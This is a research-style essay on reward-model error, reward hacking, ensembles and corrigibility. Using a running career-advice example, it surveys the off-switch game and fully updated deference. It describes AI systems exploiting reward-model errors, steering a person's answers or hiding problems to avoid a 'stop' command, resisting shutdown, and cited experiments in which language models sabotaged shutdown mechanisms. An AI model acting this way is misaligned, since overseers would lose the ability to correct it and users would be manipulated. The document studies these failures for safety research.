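Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on answers like those in the training data. Whether a low average error limits regret after optimisation depends on how rare the rarest answers are. Let ε be the average absolute error, and D the share of the training data that the rarest possible answer makes up. An AI that picks the answer with the highest score goes wrong only if it underrates the best answer, overrates the one it picks, or both. These two errors together cannot exceed ε/D, so:

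regret ≤ ε / D

If the possible answers are Ana's three jobs, with each making up a third of the data, and ε is 0.1, then her regret is at most 0.3. Her regret shrinks to zero as ε does. But if one possible answer makes up only a millionth of the data, the same ε gives a limit on regret of 100,000, which is too high to be useful.

Suppose every ordinary answer is worth 1 and the reward model scores it correctly. One harmful answer, which makes up a millionth of the data, is worth 0 but scores 2. The average error is only 0.000002, yet an AI that maximises the score always gives the harmful answer.

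A penalty on KL divergence helps only if it is strong enough, and a designer can't choose a safe weight for it without knowing the size of the reward model's error. If the original language model chooses answers in the same proportions as the data, the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, the harmful answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others but still has only a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. With β at 0.05, that chance rises to 99.8 per cent.

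Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a given distribution of training data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are distributions under which regret can be high, and that penalties like the one on KL divergence do not remove the problem. In practice, low error may still accompany low regret. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to picking the best of 1,000 answers.

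### Ensembles and the errors their members share

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with ensembles of five proxies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. Human raters often disagree, so in some runs the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the gold model's labels. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

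With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but taking the mean failed when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01, to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reached a similar gold score to a full ensemble of three using one model with three output layers, which takes much less compute.

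These are large gains for a simple method. But randomly flipped labels are an easy kind of noise to handle, because they do not favour any kind of answer. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, every member of the ensemble learns that preference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward model to get a high score. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they generalised better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. However, some kinds of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

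Combining the scores cannot remove an error that all the members share. Suppose each member's error is a shared part c plus a part of its own with standard deviation s. Disagreement between the members depends only on s. If c is 2 and s is 0.5, five members overrate an answer by 2 on average. Subtracting half of the variance lowers the score by about 0.13. Taking the lowest of the five scores lowers it by about 0.58 on average, so the ensemble still overrates the answer by about 1.4. Using a hundred members would bring the mean error closer to 2.

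If Ana overworks from habit, five reward models trained on her overtime record would all score overtime as if she preferred it. Agreement among the models is therefore much weaker evidence for a score than strong disagreement is against it.

### Deriving the penalty

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trying several values. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a principle. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost for moving away from p, so the pessimistic reward is:

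r̃ = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL divergence of Q from p]

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β), which gives low rewards more weight. Substituting this back leaves:

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation has a standard form:

E[e^(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives:

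r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, r̃ approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score. Coste and colleagues' three rules are therefore versions of one formula that differ in how much they let the adversary change.

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when an ensemble splits into groups, such as when eight of ten members score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1.

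| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.2, the approximation is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. They also note that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

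Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty in training as β, which would leave no extra setting to choose, though they acknowledge that the two settings have different roles and need not be equal. The suggestion looks doubtful in practice, because Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a λ of 50, but the best value in their best-of-n runs was 0.5. The main text of Hahami and colleagues' paper contains no experiments.

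An equally standard argument, which treats choosing answers as Bayesian inference, gives the opposite adjustment, μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. Caution therefore doesn't follow from probability theory alone. The designer adds it by assuming an adversary, which is reasonable when a powerful optimiser is searching for the reward model's mistakes.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

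Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by its uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

J = μ / (1 + λ(aσₘ + bσₕ))

Here μ is the average of several value estimates, σₘ is the disagreement among them, σₕ is the disagreement among human raters, and a and b set how much weight each disagreement gets. The agent picks the action with the highest J.

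The main tests used small grid worlds where an agent could walk to a goal worth 10 or keep visiting a trap. Each trap visit gave an observed reward of 4 but counted against the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent fewer than the about 4,290 visits with a standard method. Another comparison in the paper gives only 10 visits for the same method on a grid of that size, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

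On a smaller grid, Singha removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but does not use them | 13.5 |
| Discounts for rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it made little difference, and each kind of disagreement caught some cases that the other missed. But the raters were three computer programs that Singha wrote. One gave steady, accurate rewards, one made the traps mildly rewarding, and one gave wildly varying rewards at the traps, so their disagreement marked the places the agent had to avoid. Singha openly assumes that the reward is badly wrong only where uncertainty is high. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate that assumption.

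Another weakness of the formula is that uncertainty can make a bad action look better. If an action has a value of −10 and uncertainty doubles the denominator, J rises to −5. Singha proves that the method behaves well only for nonnegative values. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so the effect of the discount would depend on a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Subtracting a penalty, as Coste and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

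Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, standard methods reached a return of about 350, while the discounted version stayed near 110, the level of a reference robot trained to walk without jerky movements. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator.

### Spreading behaviour across plausible rewards

All these methods look for one best way to behave. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose training a model to vary its answers so that at least one is likely to be good under each plausible reward. The training draws n answers and a reward function R at random, and maximises:

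average over R and the answers of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))

Always giving the best answer would be optimal if R never varied, but when R varies, repeating one answer wastes the other draws, so the optimal policy randomises its answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derive how often to give each answer when each reward function gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to all others. With two draws and Ana's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy would give the three answers 61, 35 and 3 per cent of the time.

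Ana's actual scores include a compromise, which changes the result. With two draws, the best policy suggests the promotion about 43 per cent of the time, her present job 34 per cent and part-time work 22 per cent. If she sees both suggestions and takes the better one, her expected score is 7.3, compared with 6.2 if the AI always suggests her present job. But if the AI makes one suggestion and she follows it, the same policy gives her 5.5. Varying its suggestions therefore helps when someone who knows the true values chooses between them, but does harm when the AI acts alone. If the AI could show Ana the promotion and part-time work side by side, her expected score would rise to 9.0.

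One experiment used a small network that outputs whole numbers. One reward function favored numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favored numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards averaged to 0 for every output, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training, but with the new method it learned to produce both kinds of answer.

A larger experiment trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. The new method was less affected by the wrong judges than ordinary training was, and less affected than ensembles that used the lowest score or subtracted the standard deviation. The lowest score was a weak baseline here because each judge gives 1 only to answers that match its own target, so one wrong judge is enough to make the lowest score 0 for every answer. Picking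 out the good attempt from several is also easy in mathematics because a program can check the answers, which no program can do for career advice.

### From pooled raters to Ana

Most of these experiments combine the judgements of many people or replace people with a gold model. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40 per cent always prefer gentle advice. With enough comparisons, every reward model in an ensemble scores blunt advice ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, points higher. Uncertainty about the pooled score is then close to zero, but if Ana is as likely as anyone else to be in the minority, there is a 40 per cent chance that the score ranks the two options wrongly for her.

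A gold model has different limits as a substitute for a person. It always has a definite answer, so it cannot show what happens when someone has no settled preference. It is also a neural network much like the proxies, so they can probably imitate it more easily than they could a person. The gold-model experiments are good evidence about uncertainty from limited data and the effects of optimising too hard, but little evidence about habits such as Ana's overwork, because their labels contained either no errors or only random ones.

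Training a reward model on Ana's judgements alone would avoid the pooling, but Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons suggests that, at ten comparisons a day, she would need more than six months before the scores were much better than chance. A model that had already learned from other people's comparisons would probably need fewer from her, since *RewardUQ* found that such models make better starting points. But its scores would still mostly reflect other people's preferences on any subject that Ana had not yet judged.

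## Deciding when to ask and when to accept correction

Ana's AI could ask her what she values before it recommends a job. If it learned for certain which candidate was right, it would recommend the promotion under candidate 1, part-time work under candidate 2 and her present job under candidate 3. Those choices score 10, 10 and 7, so before hearing the answer the AI expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4

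Without asking, the AI can do no better than the present job's average of 6.2. A perfect answer is therefore worth 3.2 points, and asking is worthwhile if Ana would lose fewer points than that through delay and effort.

### What a question is worth

Most questions settle only part of the matter. The value of information for any question is

Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − best expected utility now

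Suppose the AI asks only whether Ana values income most. If she says yes, the promotion scores 10. If she says no, candidates 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and part-time work has the highest average score, 8. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the AI expects an average score of 9.0 if it asks.

| What the AI finds out | Expected score afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether candidate 3 is right | 6.4 | 0.2 |
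| Whether candidate 2 is right | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Whether candidate 1 is right | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Which of the three is right | 9.4 | 3.2 |

Candidates 1 and 2 predict the same overtime, so watching Ana's evenings can at best show whether candidate 3 is right. Watching any number of evenings is worth at most 0.2 points to the AI, while one reliable answer about income is worth 2.8.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result, that a single choice cannot make the AI certain of the true goal if every action that is best under that goal is also best under another. Suppose that on one account of Ana, staying late is her only best action, and on another, staying and going home are equally good, so she does each half the time. If the accounts start out equally probable and she stays, the probability of the first rises only to two thirds. The AI could tell the two accounts apart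 by watching Ana over many evenings, but she may be offered a promotion only once.

Answers can also be wrong. If Ana answers the question about income wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the value of her answer falls from 2.8 to 2.0, and at 20 per cent it falls to 1.2. An answer has value only if it might change what the AI does, and above about 45 per cent the AI would recommend the present job whatever she said, so her answer is worth nothing.

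In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, essentially because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that learning changes neither its options nor its utility function.

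That last condition can fail when the information concerns a person's values. A question about part-time work may make Ana want it, and then the scores the AI used to value the question no longer match her preferences. If she has no settled preference, her answer may depend on the wording, and the expected 3.2 points do not exist. Neth sets preference change aside in his argument but warns that it could matter. He cites Stuart Russell's worry that algorithms maximising social media engagement have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

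### When the AI gains by steering the answer

An AI may also expect to do better, by its own scoring, if it avoids asking a question or influences the answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which function is right.

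Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present mixture of values, in which a cake and a death each count for half a point. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake (worth 0.5) or causing three deaths (worth 1.5), so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Designers can correct this by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it would then know to be right. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, more than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent asks.

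The corrected agent can still go wrong if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its values change only when it hears them say so. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Staying silent leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so it stays silent. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would sacrifice some utility to hear them say "cake".

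Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. The agent's actions must not change the probability it expects to assign to each utility function later. The agent can still learn, since a probability of 0.5 can move to 0 or 1 if both are equally likely. But if the agent knows it will be told "cake", it must already value cake.

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects the programmers to say that the harder one is right. Both functions keep an expected probability of 0.5, yet the agent would rather not hear their answer, because it would then have to produce one of the harder thing instead of three of the easier one. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He does not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and he suspects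 it may be too strict to be useful.

Ana's AI would have a motive to steer her if it treated her answer as deciding her values instead of as evidence about them. Suppose a neutral question would lead her to say she wants a balance, under which the best job scores 7. A question that begins with money would lead her to say she values income, under which the promotion scores 10. The AI gains 3 points by asking the leading question, and Ana gains nothing. It could also ask when she is tired, or use ambiguous words. Armstrong writes that in extreme cases an agent might threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself. An AI that treated answers as evidence would gain nothing from a leading question, because it learns nothing from an answer it can predict.

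Armstrong also offers a simpler design, which makes the AI indifferent to changes in its values. When the designers replace utility function u with v, the AI receives a constant adjustment:

new score = v − (the v it expects after the change) + (the u it would have expected without the change)

If Ana's AI expects a utility of 10 from pursuing income and 7 from pursuing a balance, the adjustment adds 3 after its utility function changes. The AI expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to learn Ana's values, or to protect the mechanism that lets people change the AI's values. Before the change, it would sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain under its present function.

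### The off-switch game

Letting Ana veto an action is a way of asking her and accepting the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has an incentive to allow a veto. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Switching the robot off has a utility of 0.

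Suppose Ana's AI has found her a job at another firm and could accept it for her. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the job being worth 10 more to her than doing nothing, and 0.4 to its being worth 8 less.

- Accept at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- Propose it to someone who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The veto adds 3.2 because it removes the harmful cases and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad.

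Now suppose Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the job is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

This exceeds 2.8 when e is below about 35 per cent. The more confident the AI is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate from her.

| Probability that the job is good | Accept at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Deferring pays below an error rate of |
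|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A constant error rate is crude, since people err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic choice model for the human and a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², for the robot's belief about the action's value. They derive:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(human overrules the robot)

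Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. If she never errs and μ is 3, deferring to her gains 0.25 when σ is 3 and 1.19 when σ is 6. If she presses the switch at random, s is 0 and deferring gains nothing. Their example of a person who should not have a veto is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and logistic errors as unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the pattern of beliefs and errors.

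In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the robot in its model can learn about the human's utility only from whether the human presses the off switch. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

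### Listening without obeying

Neth challenges the game with an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice could be anything from −10 to 90, with equal probability. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice never errs, she approves 90 per cent of the time, and the hotel is worth 45 on average when she does, so deferring to her is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

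At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of what she said. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does not make Rob worse off. But deferring takes away his option of ignoring her, so an AI can value information about people and still refuse to let them decide.

One objection is that Rob is right to overrule Alice, since her "no" is probably a slip if he has good reason to think that she wants the hotel. Neth accepts this when Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people whose AI has been given the wrong goal, and a correct prior over human values is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function. Neth also doubts that misleading signals are rare, because a system can mishear people, and people lie about what they want, even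 to themselves. A single failure to defer could do lasting harm if the AI's plan is irreversible. His example, taken from Russell, is a plan to fight climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

Neth's other argument concerns AIs that don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real AI could not be certain of updating correctly. An AI that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will sometimes have a reason to refuse free information. Some AIs that give extra weight to bad outcomes will too, because the information might mislead them.

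This conflicts with the cautious rules for choosing Ana's job, which protect her from the AI's mistakes about her but can also stop it from accepting her corrections. If there is any chance that her answer is wrong, taking whichever job it favours could end with a score of 0, while her present job never scores below 6. An AI that judges plans by their worst case would therefore not choose her job based on her answer.

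The example shows that deference can fail, not that it usually will. When the AI is unsure and the stakes are large on both sides, as with the job at the other firm, it will defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

### Fully updated deference

Ana's AI tolerates less human error as it learns. If further evidence raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.99, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 0.8 per cent of the time. Once it is certain, it gains nothing from even a perfect human's veto. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI has reason to defer only while it expects people to know something about its goal that it doesn't, and it loses that reason even if what it has learned is wrong.

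*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an AI with three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out that theory. Suppose the AI would score 10 by making whichever of the other two things people want, and people left to themselves would score 6. Picking one of the two at random has an expected score of 5, and making an even mixture also scores 5, so letting people switch the AI off looks best.

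However, the AI could avoid the switch, find out which theory is right and then act on it, for a score of 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The outcome is terrible for people, who wanted neither paperclips nor staples.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help, because the AI would then treat its average over the theories as a fixed goal, as with Yudkowsky's coin in a sealed box. It would also have no reason to defer to people. Deferring is useful only if people's actions depend on which theory is right, and in that case the AI can resolve the uncertainty by watching them.

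### Is a wrong prior the real fault?

Ivan Vendrov argues that if an AI's candidates include the true utility function and its beliefs are sound, it is probably right when it concludes that shutdown would be bad for people. In that case, people should want it to carry on. In the paperclip story, the AI gave the true function a probability of 0 from the start, so it could never learn what people wanted. Vendrov blames that prior for the failure, along with competitive pressure, because developers tend to select AI systems for effective action rather than accurate beliefs. He does not conclude that uncertainty about utility is a promising approach, since it may only move the difficulty to another part of the model.

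Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that a wrong prior is the problem many researchers had hoped to escape. They expect that any prior they can write down will be wrong, or that human values cannot be identified from the available data, and they wanted an AI that would accept correction anyway. Uncertainty cannot provide this once the AI has used all the evidence (the problem of fully updated deference), so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. Christiano thinks an AI might instead learn that people want it to accept correction, as one preference among others. Fully updated deference might then not matter much, but the solution would not have come from uncertainty about utility.

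Christiano also reports a conversation with Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and co-wrote the off-switch paper. As Christiano understood him, Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit. But he thinks cognitive science might keep up with AI progress, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI automates much of the cognitive science.

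*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports Russell's reply that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out everything else, which a designer should never allow. He says that while the AI remains uncertain, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. If observing might itself do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask about that too. He adds that a prior might exclude the true utility function but include one that differs from it by 0.1 per cent. If maximising that function gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable utility, the result would be "still probably way better than their own unaided efforts".

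Yudkowsky argues that the AI doesn't need to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when it expects that no further evidence will be worth the effort of gathering, and it can predict when it will reach that point and protect itself in advance. He believes that every learning rule anyone can now state would leave the AI at that point with an average utility function far from human values. If someone did find a correct rule, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but people still could not switch it off, so a mistake in the code would be permanent.

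Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent describes the result of maximising the nearly correct function. The railway example showed that a function can be nearly correct without giving that result, so his reply works only if designers can ensure low regret after optimisation.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a wrong model can remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, models a robot and a human who share a goal that only the human knows. The robot's incentive to obey depends on the command carrying information about which actions are valuable, and Carey constructs cases in which errors in the programmed reward function remove that incentive.

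The same thing can happen to Ana. Her AI's three candidates omit respect and score her present job at 6, 6 and 7. Suppose the AI is about to renew her contract, and all three candidates score leaving the firm at 3. Renewing scores higher under every candidate, so the AI can explain a veto only as a mistake, and it won't defer to her if she ever makes mistakes. If it gave a 2 per cent probability to the candidate that includes respect and scores the job at −20, it would defer as long as she was wrong less than about 13 per cent of the time.

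This supports Russell's advice to keep the prior broad, but it works only because someone thought of respect. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct, but he finds problems with simple ways of building them.

### When Ana cannot rank the options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns from a person's actual comparisons. They assume that the robot maximises her expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and knows how noisy her choices are. They approximate its posterior by a normal distribution and reach four results:

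| | The person never errs | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is certain of her utilities | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

Uncertainty is thus necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that used various approximations of the posterior did defer, and they differed little from one another. This is evidence against using an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer one score, to decide when to ask.

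If asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who never errs. An uncertain robot defers only when the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. For Ana's job offer at a probability of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 would stop the AI from asking, because a perfect veto adds only 0.08.

Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the person has no reason to lie about her preferences, since the robot is trying to satisfy them. The proof covers one person and one robot that serves only her. It does not address Neth's worry that people deceive themselves.

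The robot and the person must also share beliefs about the world. Ana might veto the job at the other firm because she thinks the firm is failing, even though the AI has seen accounts that show it is healthy. Her veto then reflects her beliefs more than her values. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge work by Garber and colleagues showing that such differences in belief undermine the guarantees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that these differences can also be a reason to have an off switch, because the human may know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't.

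Another assumption is that the person can rank any two options. Suppose Ana cares about both income and free time but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The promotion scores 10 for income and 0 for free time, and part-time work scores the reverse. If an interviewer makes her choose on different days, she may go by whichever matters more to her that day and pick each job half the time. An AI that assumes a single utility function will treat the variation as error and give her veto less weight, although she has made no mistake.

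Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices of this kind make a rational person look error-prone. A robot that treats what it has learned as certain will then never defer to her. They consider this a basic flaw in how developers train language models on human preferences, because annotators usually have to choose one of two answers.

Their remedy is to let people say that they cannot compare two options. The AI then learns several utility functions and ranks options only where all the functions agree, as in Eckersley's partial orders. With this change, deferring to someone who does not err is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is clearly better, though deferring may not be the best option either. For Ana, the AI would not recommend either the promotion or part-time work over the other, which may be the honest answer.

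### Putting the shutdown command first

Benavoli and colleagues also look for a way to make an AI obey a shutdown command whatever it believes about the person's other preferences. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

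One approach is to give the AI bonus utility for obeying. Suppose it gets 100 points for shutting down on command and 3 for each task it completes. With 33 tasks left it shuts down, because the tasks are worth only 99 points, but with 34 left they are worth 102 and it keeps working. Any finite bonus fails if the AI might have enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes the AI useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 1, so it can no longer rank a good job above a bad one.

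Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic order. The AI first compares two actions by whether they obey the command, and considers the tasks only if the actions tie, so no number of completed tasks can make up for disobeying. This order violates the continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so a single number for each outcome can no longer represent the AI's preferences. The designers would build in the first comparison and let the AI learn only the second, because preference data might not teach the AI that shutting down is good when someone has asked for it and bad otherwise.

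This priority does not come from uncertainty, so it would not disappear as the AI learned more, and the problem of fully updated deference does not apply to it. But strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and therefore refuses to drive, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most of this problem, provided something safe happens afterwards, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Even so, an AI that could make its obedience slightly more reliable by checking the switch again would have a reason to keep checking it and never start work.

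The model also treats the command as given, although an AI could influence whether Ana gives it. Obeying "stop" and obeying "continue" tie in the first comparison, so the AI's preference between them depends on the tasks, and it can complete more tasks if she never says "stop". It might therefore hide a problem that would make her say "stop", which is Armstrong's steering problem again. Benavoli and colleagues leave to future work both decisions that unfold over time and how to build such a system.
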